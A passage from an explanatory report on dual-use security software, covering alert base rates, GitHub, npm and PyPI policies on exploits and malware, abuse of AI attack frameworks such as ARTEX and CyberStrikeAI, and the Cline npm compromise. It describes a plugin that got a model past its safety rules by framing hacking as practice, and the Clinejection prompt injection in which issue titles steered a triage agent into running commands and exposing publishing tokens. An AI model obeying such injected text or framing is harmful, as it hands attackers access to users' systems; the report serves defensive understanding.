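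Five malicious uses a day is also a lot. If the company had only five a year, the same rule would still raise about 18,000 false alarms a year, and roughly one alert in 3,700 would be real.

Context can improve these results. In the original example, there are 10,000 legitimate uses for every malicious one. The rule is 990 times as likely to report a malicious use as a legitimate one (99% divided by 0.1%), so an alert reduces the odds against an attack from 10,000:1 to about 10:1. Suppose the security team keeps only alerts in which an unusual parent process started the tool. If this is true of 80% of detected attacks and 5% of false alarms, it is 16 times as common among the attacks. The odds become about 1.6:1 in favor of an attack, so 61% of the remaining alerts are real.

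| Rule | False alarms a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Attacks missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 50 | 4.95 | 9% | 0.05 |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.01% | 5 | 4.95 | 50% | 0.05 |
| Unusual parent also required; 5% of false alarms have one | 2.5 | 3.96 | 61% | 1.04 |
| Unusual parent also required; 25% of false alarms have one | 12.5 | 3.96 | 24% | 1.04 |

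The last row is there because the 5% may be too optimistic. The legitimate uses that set off the original rule are probably the ones that most resemble attacks, so they may have unusual parent processes more often than other legitimate uses. Checking the parent process helps much less if it mostly repeats what the original rule already detected.

By comparison, starting a system tool is weak evidence that a program is malicious. In Barr-Smith and colleagues' samples, this behavior was only about 4.6 times as common in ordinary malware as in legitimate programs. Their figures describe program files, not individual uses of a tool, but if the odds against an attack were thousands to one, evidence of that strength would still leave an attack very unlikely.

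Requiring an unusual parent also makes the rule miss more attacks, about one a day instead of one every 20 days. A security team can avoid most of this loss by using context to rank the alerts instead of discarding any. Analysts would look first at the six or seven with an unusual parent, then work through the other 48 or so as time allows. A rule can be good enough for alerts but not for automatic blocking. A large company can review 55 alerts a day, but if the original rule blocked everything it reported, it would interrupt 50 legitimate tasks a day to stop 5 malicious ones.

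## Hacking tools on public code hosts, and the AI versions of 2026

Few office workers need software that breaks into computers, so a company can block it with much less disruption than blocking PowerShell would cause. But organizations hire penetration testers to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, and these testers rely on offensive security tools, which is attack software that its makers intend for authorized testing. Many of these tools are free on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers publish and develop code. Antivirus vendors have to decide whether to detect such a tool, while GitHub has to decide whether to let the public download it.

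### GitHub's rule and the Exchange exploit

In March 2021 a security researcher uploaded code to GitHub for exploiting the ProxyLogon flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft had already disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored groups were using the flaws to break into servers around the world. GitHub removed the code. According to The Hacker News, GitHub cited its acceptable use policies and said the code was "for a recently disclosed vulnerability that is being actively exploited."

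Widespread criticism followed. GitHub was in an awkward position because its owner made the vulnerable product. GitHub's stated reason would also have applied to a lot of useful research, since defenders most want to study a flaw while attackers are using it.

In April GitHub proposed new wording and invited public comments until June 1. *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (Hanley, 2021) distinguished "actively harmful content", which GitHub would not allow, from "at-rest code in support of security research", which it would welcome. Under this distinction, an exploit stored in a repository (a project's collection of files) for people to read is acceptable, but it becomes a problem when an attack downloads it from there.

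GitHub adopted the revised policy in June. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, it acknowledged that people could have misread the earlier wording as hostile to dual-use projects. The new policy explicitly permitted these projects, and GitHub assumed that their developers meant well.

GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* rule bans using the site "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms". Examples include delivering malicious programs from GitHub and using it to control machines in an attack. GitHub's definition of technical harms covers physical damage, lost data, outages and overuse of resources, but only if the content had no stated or implied dual-use purpose before the abuse. The definition doesn't mention data theft, although some readers would count it as lost data.

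GitHub may restrict dual-use content only in rare cases, when abuse is "very widespread" and attackers are using GitHub itself to distribute the code in an ongoing attack. It usually does this by requiring visitors to log in, which can stop an attack that downloads the file automatically but still lets researchers with accounts read it. GitHub disables access or removes the content only as a last resort, when it can't require a login.

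Any restriction applies to one specific copy and is temporary where feasible. GitHub says that it does not aim to permanently purge dual-use content or copies of it. Project owners can appeal. GitHub recommends, but does not require, that they label dangerous content with a disclaimer and give a contact address for complaints. It treats npm differently because people mainly use that registry to install and run code.

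Under the present rule, the Exchange exploit would probably have stayed online unless attackers were fetching it from GitHub. The Hacker News interpreted the revision similarly. But the rule leaves a large gap, because attackers can download a tool once, run it from their own servers and break into hundreds of organizations without using GitHub again.

### The argument over publishing offensive tools

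GitHub defends hosting this material as educational and a net benefit to the security community. An administrator can use a published exploit to check that a patch works, and an analyst can study a tool's code to learn how to detect it. A small organization can test its defenses without buying a commercial product. Skilled attackers can write or buy their own tools, so a ban on publishing would probably hurt them less than it would hurt defenders.

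The main argument against publishing such tools is that it helps less skilled attackers, who couldn't write them themselves. Attackers can also start using a new exploit more easily than a large organization can patch all its servers. Check Point Research has a similar worry about LOLDrivers and other public catalogs of flawed drivers.

The balance between these arguments depends on the tool. A published exploit loses most of its value once the flaw is patched, but a general attack framework remains useful because it can look for other flaws. AI adds to the concern by supplying some of the skill that an attacker lacks. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework*, a notice issued on November 13, 2026, warns that people with minimal technical expertise can use ARTEX, an AI tool, to attack several targets at once.

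Attackers still need skill to use free code. Ian Gray of the threat intelligence company Flashpoint said in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) that criminals were still working out how to run the new frameworks. On Russian-language forums, people were asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn. Gray expects this obstacle to shrink if someone starts selling access to a ready-made service.

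CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) concludes that these frameworks let attackers work faster and on a larger scale but don't change their techniques or the flaws they target. This somewhat favors publication, because defenders can use the same tools to find those flaws in their own systems first. But an organization that is slow to install ordinary patches seems unlikely to run its own AI penetration tests.

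### How Cobalt Strike became a sign of an intrusion

Cobalt Strike is an offensive tool from 2012 that simulates how hackers break into a network and control the computers they have taken over. Its maker sells it under license, but ransomware gangs and state-sponsored groups have widely used pirated copies, according to *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after 'AI-driven' security incident* (Martin, 2026).

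This history gives antivirus vendors a strong reason to detect Cobalt Strike. A company that finds it on its network and hasn't hired penetration testers almost certainly has an intruder. A false alarm also does less harm than it would with a remote support program. Testers expect defenders to try to stop them, and their client may be paying partly to learn whether its security products detect the attack.

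In 2024, police forces from several countries acted against hundreds of pirated and unlicensed installations of Cobalt Strike. Fortra, which sells the software, says this contributed to an 80% drop in malicious use, but the company has an interest in showing that its product is under control, and nobody can count every hidden copy. The operation was easier because investigators could treat an unlicensed copy as illegitimate before they knew exactly what its user was doing.

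After a security incident in late 2026, Fortra revoked all its customers' licenses and released a version that rejects the old keys. This forced paying customers to update, but presumably did little about cracked copies that already ignored the license check.

### ARTEX

ARTEX is both an offensive security tool and an agent framework. The user connects a language model from an outside provider and describes a goal in ordinary language. ARTEX then assigns parts of the work, such as studying the target or collecting data, to different AI agents. Its developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, said that ARTEX was for authorized security testing within a defined scope. In *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, Greig (2026) names him as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer.

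The FBI says ARTEX appeared on GitHub in July 2026, while Greig says August. The FBI also reports that the project gained an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, which are users' bookmarks, within ten weeks. If those ten weeks ended when the developer withdrew it on October 8, they began on July 30. The end of July is a reasonable guess, then, and the two accounts may differ by only a few days.

Attackers began abusing ARTEX almost immediately. According to the FBI, a variety of attackers had been using it since at least August, and some got from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Another attack affected ConnectWise's cloud backup service and gave the intruders access to more than 2,250 customer environments. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed that attack to Chinese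 state-backed groups. Intruders abused ConnectWise's ScreenConnect and broke into its backup service within two years of each other.

Criminals also used ARTEX. Amazon found a group that stole the credentials people use to pay for AI models, then used them to pay for the models that ran its search for more credentials.

ARTEX has no model of its own, so a model provider could in principle refuse to help. But the FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These were capable and fairly cheap, and showed no observable safeguards when the user described the work as penetration testing. Code hosts accept offensive tools on the same grounds, and neither the host nor the model can easily verify that the target's owner has given permission.

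On October 8 the developer posted a statement and took ARTEX off GitHub. Cox (2026), in *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'*, quotes him as calling the malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent". He denied any association with the attacks, stopped updating the public version and said he was moving to closed-source development.

By then other people had their own copies. The FBI lists community forks (copies that others can develop separately), versions adapted for particular languages or regions, archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. Cox (2026) found several people still distributing ARTEX on GitHub in late November and asked them about requests to take it down. One gave the answer quoted in the article's title, *I'm not going to remove the repository*.

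GitHub's policy seems to allow this. ARTEX had a stated dual-use purpose before the abuse, and attackers generally run it from their own servers instead of having each victim's computer fetch it from GitHub. Even "very widespread" abuse would therefore not meet the policy's condition for restricting it. This is only a reading of the wording, and GitHub could decide differently about a particular copy, such as one that advertises its use against real victims.

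### CyberStrikeAI

The security company ThreatBook bought the open-source project CyberStrikeAI toward the end of September 2026. By then, attackers could choose from several such frameworks. The project's GitHub page carried an instruction to use it only on systems that users owned or had explicit permission to test. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) describes a design that included human oversight and a record of what the agents did. These features help a professional tester who has to account for every step, but they don't prevent anyone else from using the software.

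Kaspersky found attackers using CyberStrikeAI against educational organizations in Africa and Latin America. After breaking in, the attackers used it to extend their access until they controlled the whole network.

*Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), which Microsoft published on December 1, analyzes another case. The victim was an unnamed internet service provider. The first commands investigators recovered came from one of its Linux servers. About seven minutes later, the attackers were querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers. Within 13 minutes, they had put web shells (small programs that let an outsider run commands through a website) on three more servers.

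The methods were mostly familiar. The attackers stood out for how quickly they adjusted after a failure, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). When a login or connection didn't work, they changed the account, settings or route and tried again. They also ran several lines of work at once. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) quotes Microsoft's caution that the timings leave out any preparation before the first recorded event, so the whole attack may have taken much longer.

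Microsoft connected the attack to CyberStrikeAI because the compromised servers communicated with an address that also hosted a CyberStrikeAI console. This is good evidence that the attackers had the tool, but it doesn't show which actions the AI carried out and which the attackers did themselves. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw the same habits in seven more intrusions but did not call the attack fully autonomous.

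On November 26, about two months after buying CyberStrikeAI, ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version because of the abuse. It said it had permanently removed the platform and related projects from GitHub and similar sites. A closed edition with more features is still available, but only to companies whose identity ThreatBook has verified. ThreatBook also had a commercial reason to close the free version, which competed with the paid one, but the abuse alone could explain the decision.

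Before its removal, the project had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars. The Hacker News found that independent forks were still accessible four days after ThreatBook's announcement.

### What withdrawal achieved

Neither withdrawal stopped people from using the tool. In early November, about four weeks after ARTEX left GitHub, the security company Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet. Some may have belonged to legitimate testers, and the count missed consoles behind firewalls. Without a comparable count from before October 8, it is unclear whether use had risen or fallen.

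In the internet provider case, the attackers replaced their CyberStrikeAI console with a modified version of ARTEX, renamed Hounded, during the month before Microsoft's report, so they set up ARTEX on that server after its author had withdrawn it. ThreatBook didn't discontinue CyberStrikeAI until late November, so the withdrawal of CyberStrikeAI may have had nothing to do with the switch. Either way, an attacker who lost one framework could evidently move to another.

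Attacks using these frameworks also continued. CISA reported that, as of November, it had responded to numerous incidents involving them at US government bodies and critical infrastructure organizations. Otto mentions breaches linked to such frameworks at the CIA, the Treasury Department and the College Board, a nonprofit that runs college entrance exams. Abuse might have grown faster if both projects had stayed up, but nobody can test that.

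Withdrawing the tools probably had some smaller effects. It ended the original developer's public updates to ARTEX and removed the obvious place to get either tool. Anyone who wants a free copy must now trust one supplied by a stranger. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that one copy of ARTEX contained a backdoor, and ThreatBook advised users to question the safety of CyberStrikeAI forks. The risk may deter professional testers more than criminals, because professionals are responsible for their clients' data.

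People who still share ARTEX can reasonably argue that deleting one copy would change little while others remain. But each of them can make the same argument, and together they keep the tool easy to find. The argument is also weaker for a fork that someone is still improving, because an attacker can't get future improvements from an old copy.

Both withdrawals came late, which limited their effect. By then, ARTEX had been public for roughly ten weeks, and more than a thousand people had forked CyberStrikeAI. An author has much more control before the first release and can, for instance, give the tool only to known testers. ThreatBook now does something similar with its verified customers, though it is too early to know how well the checks work. Charging money is not enough to keep a tool from attackers, because the FBI lists the paid ARTEX PRO among the versions still available to them.

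The Cobalt Strike operation suggests that acting against running copies can achieve more than withdrawing the code. That would be harder with ARTEX, because people can generally keep and share open-source software they already have. A copy on a server therefore doesn't by itself show that the user is a criminal. Investigators would first need to connect the server to an attack, as Microsoft did with the CyberStrikeAI console.

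### Why attack tools are easier to label

CISA groups ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI with Cairn, PentAGI and HexStrike as "agentic offensive frameworks". Like Kaspersky's "RemoteAdmin", the term describes the tools' purpose without implying that their developers are criminals, so a legitimate tester would have little reason to object to it.

This label is more useful to a security team than "RemoteAdmin" because authorized attacks are rare and need approval. Suppose a company commissions two tests a year with a tool like ARTEX and suffers one real attack with it. If every use triggered an alert, one alert in three would be for a real attack, and the security team could rule out the other two by checking its schedule of approved tests. But if the company's programmers start a general-purpose agent 500 times a day, alerting on every use would be useless, because one attack a year with that agent would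 be mixed in with about 182,500 ordinary uses.

A general-purpose agent can still do much of what ARTEX does. Italy's cybersecurity agency observed attacks that used DeepSeek Harness, software for running AI agents, with a plugin called "Red Team Mode". According to Otto, the plugin got around the model's safety rules by instructing it to treat hacking tasks as practice exercises. One agent coordinated five others, and together they compromised large numbers of systems within hours. An analyst could fairly label the plugin an offensive tool, but labeling DeepSeek Harness that way would also affect people who use it for other work. The same problem arises with OpenClaw.

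Even an accurate label for ARTEX may not protect the victim directly, because the framework usually runs on the attacker's server, which the victim's antivirus program can't scan. CISA therefore advises organizations to watch for its effects, such as sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. When an attacker instead installs a general-purpose agent on the victim's own computer, a scanner can easily find the program, but the file alone doesn't show whether the owner or an attacker installed it.

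## How package registries define a malicious package

Someone who downloads ARTEX from GitHub can read its code before running any of it. Users of package registries have less time to do so. When a programmer installs a package, the package manager also fetches its dependencies and their dependencies, any of which may have an install script, and few programmers read all that code first.

GitHub, which owns npm, has stricter rules for the registry than for its code-hosting site because it sees npm as a place where people install and run code rather than study it. npm's terms ban viruses, back doors and spyware, even when someone submits them for research. The terms allow tools "designed and documented explicitly to assist in security research", but not malware or exploits that use the registry to reach their victims.

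### The OpenSSF definition

OpenSSF (2023), an industry group for open-source security, maintains a public collection of reports on malicious packages. OSV publishes them under identifiers that begin with "MAL", as in its Cline entry. The collection's README file, as it stood in May 2025, sets three conditions, all of which a package must meet:

1. It is publicly available in a package registry.
2. Installing or using it would require incident response, or it sends out an identifier that an attacker could use directly against the victim.
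3. It violates the registry's terms, or people would reasonably expect the registry to remove it.

The second condition is that the package must compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems in a way that makes incident response necessary. Incident response is the work of finding out what an attack did and repairing the damage. The condition therefore depends on what the victim would have to do next, not on what the author intended. It also covers packages that are harmless to install but cause harm when someone uses them.

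The alternative criterion about identifiers covers smaller thefts. OpenSSF gives the example of a username, which an attacker could use for phishing or guessing passwords. OpenSSF does not consider usage tracking malicious in itself, so a package that only counts its installations is acceptable.

The third condition makes the verdict depend partly on the registry. OpenSSF accepts reports of packages with deliberately unreadable code, even if they are not clearly malicious, when the registry forbids such code, as PyPI (the main Python registry) does. The other half of the condition is somewhat circular, because registries remove packages for being malicious, and this condition treats a package as malicious partly because the registry ought to remove it. The second condition limits this by excluding packages that would not require anyone to clean up a computer, such as one that may have to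 come down only because it infringes a copyright.

OpenSSF does not consider offensive security tools malicious unless they execute "malicious payloads" during installation. It accepts that finding one on a network may be a sign of an intrusion, but says the package itself is not to blame. The README doesn't define "malicious payloads", so it is unclear whether legitimate software counts as one when a package installs it without the user's consent. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026), a guest post on OpenSSF's site, lists offensive security tooling among the things the collection covers, so even people who work with the records can miss the exclusion.

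OpenSSF classes a package that exploits dependency confusion as malicious even if its publisher meant no harm. In this attack, someone publishes a package under the same name as a company's internal one, so that the company's computers may fetch the public package by mistake. Even an empty package of this kind counts, because the company would still have to investigate. OpenSSF's collection of malicious packages explicitly covers the activity of security researchers.

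These records now affect many people who never look them up. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that GitHub imports them into its own database, which can alert programmers in eight package ecosystems. GitHub doesn't review each record first, because a delay of days would help an attacker who is stealing passwords now. It stops an import that contains unusually many records, and can undo a bad batch all at once. It justifies the lack of review by calling a malware report "close to binary". That is fair for a password stealer, but not for a package whose payload has legitimate uses. OpenSSF can withdraw a mistaken report, or mark only some versions as mistaken, but it keeps the report in the collection.

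### npm's policy on dual-use packages

npm's Dual-Use Content Policy, dated July 28, 2026, covers legitimate packages with security-related capabilities that "can resemble malicious software to automated scanning." Its examples are penetration-testing tools, security research utilities and tools that make code hard to read. The definition depends on npm's scanner as well as on the software, so the same package could enter or leave the category when npm changes its detection rules.

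npm's policy permits dual-use packages but requires their maintainers to declare them in two places. Maintainers must add a `contentPolicy` field with the class "dual-use" to package.json, the file that describes a package. They must also include a text file named DISCLOSURE that explains the sensitive functions and their legitimate use. npm says its reviewers may use this file. The policy doesn't mention any warning to people who install the package, so the declaration mostly informs npm.

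A declaration may lead to extra scanning or a review, and it does not guarantee publication. npm still bans malware whatever the maintainer declares. New versions must keep both the field and the file unless npm agrees that they can be removed.

Declared packages must also follow stricter publishing rules. A maintainer must confirm each release with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They can do this while publishing or when approving a staged release, which npm holds until a maintainer approves it. GitHub's announcement, *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, says an automated system may also publish directly through trusted publishing, which releases packages without a stored password or token. But the policy allows trusted publishing only for staging. Maintainers would be wise to follow the policy, which is more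 detailed on this point.

The main critic is OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages and publishes security tools that may need a declaration. Its *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* argues that "No attacker will ever file a DISCLOSURE", so only honest developers will do the paperwork. This is probably close to the truth, but the declaration can still be useful. If most honest developers declare their attack tools, an undeclared one deserves more suspicion. The two-factor authentication rule also makes it harder for someone with a stolen token to publish a new version of a declared tool.

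OpenSourceMalware's complaint about uncertainty is stronger. npm is emailing maintainers whose packages it might otherwise block, but maintainers cannot check whether they are on its list. The policy also doesn't mention researchers who publish harmless packages to demonstrate dependency confusion. In *npm Security Measures and Challenges for Pentesters & Red Teamers*, a discussion on GitHub's community forum, a penetration tester describes doing this for a client with a short piece of JavaScript. npm suspended the tester's account, so the tester could no longer transfer the package name to the client. A reply points out that npm's or GitHub's support staff could still transfer it, but the tester had been asking npm for help for eight months. npm's caution is understandable, since a stranger's demonstration looks just like an attack, but the suspension also delayed the fix for the client.

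### Scanning before release

npm announced the policy together with a scan of every new package version before anyone can install it. After the scan, npm publishes the version, holds it for manual review or blocks it. The delay is typically about five minutes, but can reach 15 or more at busy times or for large packages. If npm blocks a version, the publisher "may receive a notification with the option to appeal." npm may also act against the publisher's account, depending on how serious the finding is and how confident npm is in it. The announcement doesn't say how long an appeal takes, which could matter a lot to a maintainer who is trying to release an urgent fix.

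npm was already scanning packages, but it did so after release. In April 2026, GitHub wrote that it scanned every version and that a person confirmed each detection before npm acted. People publish more than 30,000 npm packages a day, and hundreds contain malicious code. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of the legitimate ones would therefore stop about 300 a day. If 300 others were malicious and the scanner caught them all, about half of the packages it stopped would be innocent.

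OpenSourceMalware argues that npm cannot have people checking hundreds of detections a day and also promise an answer in five minutes. Both could be true if the scanner releases most packages automatically and people review the doubtful ones. But npm has not said whether a person confirms every block, and it has published no figures on missed malware or false alarms.

Early on, npm's scanner missed a well-known worm, a type of malware that spreads by itself. On September 7, 2026, someone published four packages containing the worm, which had already spread through npm in May. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that the malicious file had the same hash as in May, and that the hash was public. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido called matching it "a lookup, not a hard problem." OpenSourceMalware suspects that a developer released the old code by accident, and notes that the attackers'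 servers were already offline, which reduced the danger. The scanner should still have recognized the file, but one failure can't show how often it misses malware.

OpenSourceMalware expects npm to catch crude attacks but miss those that keep the harmful part out of the package, for instance by downloading it later. This is plausible because a quick scan of a package's files can't show what a server will send in the future.

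npm has also removed a legitimate package because of its publisher. Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage* describes what happened to stylus, a tool for styling web pages, in July 2025. An account connected with stylus had published a different, malicious package. npm banned the account and marked all its packages as malicious, including stylus, which had never contained malicious code. Other projects could not build their software for about 12 hours. Companies with their own stored copies of npm packages had a shorter outage or none.

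The new scan might not prevent this kind of mistake, because nothing in the stylus files had caused it. npm's published procedure for confirmed malware is to remove the package, put a placeholder under its name and issue an advisory. All these steps affect people who already depend on the package as well as potential new users.

### PyPI's rules and quarantine

PyPI adapted its policy from GitHub's, which allows dual-use content for research. PyPI's version instead says that its ban on active malware "includes dual-use content", even for bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws). PyPI gives the same reason for this that GitHub gives for npm.

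The change leaves PyPI's wording inconsistent. The policy still defines banned harms as those caused by content with "no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose", a phrase PyPI took from GitHub. The sensible reading is that nobody may use PyPI to deliver an attack, even as research, but a penetration-testing tool can stay if it does nothing until its user starts it. A separate rule bans hiding what code does, even if the code is harmless.

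An older document quoted in adamcysec's *PyPI's Terms of Use* defines a malware project as one "designed to exploit or harm systems or users directly", to control hijacked computers, or to steal data. This definition depends on the project's intended purpose. OpenSSF's test is based on consequences, so it more easily covers a legitimate program that someone adds to another project as part of an attack.

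PyPI's administrators once had little choice but to delete a suspicious project, which was disruptive and almost impossible to undo. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) introduced a less drastic first step. An administrator can hide a project from installation tools and stop its owner from changing it, then review it and either restore or delete it. PyPI later made the "quarantined" status machine-readable, so installation tools can show users why a project is unavailable.

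Administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and late December 2024 and restored one, whose owner had hidden what the code did and fixed the problem when PyPI contacted them. The high deletion rate shows that administrators rarely changed their minds, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the original reports, because administrators had chosen which projects to quarantine. PyPI planned to quarantine projects automatically after enough credible reports, such as two from researchers it had approved.

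Quarantine applies to a whole project rather than a single version. PyPI recognized in 2024 that this could block access to older, clean versions if an attacker added malware to an established project, but it put off building a narrower tool because such cases were rare. In one such case in late 2026, two versions of Microsoft's official agent-framework package contained malware, probably after an account takeover, according to OpenSourceMalware.

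Speed matters because the registry has few staff. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 66% within four hours, with one full-time safety employee and some volunteers. Quarantine lets a volunteer stop installations at night, from a phone, and leave the final decision for later, which is especially useful when a project's purpose is unclear. However, PyPI's general policy says enforcement actions are permanent and gives no grounds for reversing them, so an owner may have little chance to object after the project is removed.

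### Install scripts that need approval

npm is also the name of the program that installs packages from the registry. For many years it ran install scripts automatically, including those of packages the programmer had never heard of. An old npm blog post about the danger said that the implications had been clear from the start. The company's answer at the time was to take down malicious packages when people reported them.

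That changed with npm version 12, released on July 8, 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm no longer runs the install scripts of a project's dependencies unless someone has allowed them. By default, it also refuses packages from Git repositories or other web addresses instead of the registry. pnpm, a competing program, had turned off install scripts by default in January 2025, according to Stephane Robert's blog.

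npm automatically compiles some packages when it finds a file called binding.gyp, even if the package declares no script. *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) reports that attackers had already used such files to run code and get past scanners that checked only declared scripts. The new rule in version 12 requires approval for this step too, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) had explained.

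npm skips any install script that nobody has approved, continues the installation and lists what it skipped. An optional setting makes the installation fail instead. Some packages need their scripts, including the browser-control tools Playwright and Puppeteer, which use them to download other programs. A legitimate package's install script may therefore do the same thing as an attacker's.

npm's documentation explains that an approval normally applies only to the version the programmer reviewed. If an attacker takes over the package and releases an update, its script will not run until someone approves it again. Programmers can choose to approve all future versions, which removes this protection, or approve every waiting script at once. These approvals belong to a particular project. When someone installs a program for the whole computer, they have to name the allowed packages in the command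 or in their personal settings.

The approval tool shows the command each script will run, but not which files it will read or which servers it will contact. If a script runs another file, the programmer has to open that file to learn what the script does, and many will presumably approve the script without doing so.

Gooding writes that almost every worm and password stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation, so the new default should stop a lot of current malware on computers that have version 12. Attackers can adapt by putting their code in the part of the package that runs when a programmer uses it. OpenSourceMalware lists a package called aurum-pay that, when first used, fetches a command that installs a remote access trojan.

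### What trusted publishing and provenance show

Automated build systems traditionally stored a token for publishing new versions of a package, and anyone who stole the token could publish from their own computer. Trusted publishing removes the need for a permanent token. The build service identifies the workflow (the automated series of build steps) that is trying to publish, and the registry checks that the maintainer has authorized it. GitHub adds that if a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, that is a reason to investigate whether a thief released the new version.

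A provenance attestation is a signed record of where and how a package was built and published. It helps users detect packages that did not come from the expected source code or workflow. It doesn't show that the code is safe, just as ConnectWise's signature on ScreenConnect didn't show who had chosen the settings. Gooding notes that some of the past year's malicious npm packages had valid provenance because attackers had taken over maintainers' accounts and published through the projects' normal systems.

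Socket, the security company that published Gooding's article, has pointed out that trusted publishing works with only a few build services, can't handle the first release of a new package and doesn't require two-factor authentication at publication. Staged publishing, which GitHub introduced for npm in May 2026, can address the last problem by requiring a maintainer to approve the release, but GitHub still leaves this step optional for most packages. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) sets a target of January 2027 for ending direct publication with tokens that skip two-factor authentication.

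Even a careful maintainer can lose control of an account. Adventures in Nodeland quotes the maintainer of Axios, a popular package for making web requests, who said an attacker had hijacked his browser by "lifting sessions or cookies." Because the session was already logged in, the registry could not detect that someone else was using the account.

### Payload, publisher or installation

Each of these controls covers only part of a package. Some examine the payload, others check the publisher, and install-script approval concerns only what may happen during installation.

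| Control | What it judges | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF definition | Effects of installing or using the package | Packages nobody has reported |
| npm scan | Payload, as far as the package contains it | Unrecognized code, or software the package downloads later |
| npm dual-use declaration | The maintainer's account of the payload, plus the publisher's identity | False or missing declarations |
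| PyPI quarantine | Mostly payload, after a report | Harm before anyone reports it |
| Install-script approval | Installation | Approved scripts, or code that runs later |
| Trusted publishing and provenance | Publisher and origin | A hijacked account or workflow |

Controls that examine the payload are the most likely to miss an attacker who delivers legitimate software, because the software may look exactly like what its makers released. Checking the publisher or the installation is more promising, since neither check requires the software to be harmful. But these checks can't replace a payload scan, because a dishonest publisher can release malware from their own account with accurate provenance.

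Another option is to wait, which requires no initial judgment about the package. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, now waits until a version is at least three days old before proposing a routine update. Zorz (2026) reports in *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* that GitHub also offers companies a firewall that can block brand-new versions, known malware and packages with critical vulnerabilities before installation. Douglas says that most malicious packages get an OSV classification within three days.

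Waiting to install updates helps only if somebody identifies the problem in the meantime, and it delays ordinary improvements too. It is a poor defense against malware that stays unnoticed for longer than the wait. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that began in August 2023 and reached 40,000 downloads with only eight packages.

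## The Cline package that installed OpenClaw

By February 2026 Cline's developers had set up trusted publishing for their npm package, but they had not turned off publishing with tokens. That allowed the attacker to release version 2.3.0 with a compromised token on February 17.

### Eight hours on npm

The release appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. It differed from version 2.2.3 only in package.json, which had a new version number and an install script whose only command was `npm install -g openclaw@latest`. The `-g` flag installs a program for the whole computer instead of one project, and `@latest` selects its newest release. Because nothing else had changed, Cline presumably worked as usual and its users had little reason to suspect anything.

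Cline's developers published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 seven minutes later. npm warns people about a deprecated version but does not remove it. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026), written for the security company Endor Labs, reports that the 2.3.0 files were still available for download. The developers also revoked the token. The attack did not involve their code editor extensions, which have far more users than the npm package.

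*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), a post for the security company StepSecurity, reports about 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. This was roughly normal traffic, since Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days ending February 17, or about 4,650 every eight hours.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a blog post that counted each download as one computer. The real number of affected computers was probably lower, because build servers and security scanners also download packages, sometimes repeatedly, and computers set to skip install scripts would not have received OpenClaw. But some downloads clearly did lead to installations. The Hacker News reported that Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

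Updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, because npm treats the two as separate programs. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of Cline's security advisory, therefore told people to check for OpenClaw and uninstall it if they had not meant to install it. If a developer already used OpenClaw, the Cline package would at most have updated it.

### How the attacker probably got the token

In December 2025, Cline's developers added an AI agent to their GitHub project to answer new issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with an account can post. The agent used Anthropic's model Claude and was separate from Cline and OpenClaw. The security researcher Adnan Khan explained in *Clinejection* that each issue's title became part of the agent's instructions and that the agent could run commands. A stranger could write a title that the agent would follow as an instruction, a technique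 called prompt injection. Khan tried this on his own copy of the project, and the agent ran his commands every time.

The agent had no access to the publishing tokens, but it shared temporary storage with the automated process that released Cline's nightly test versions, and that process did have them. Khan described how an attacker could tamper with the shared files, take over the nightly release and copy its tokens. Cline published its nightly and regular versions under the same npm package, so a token for one also worked for the other.

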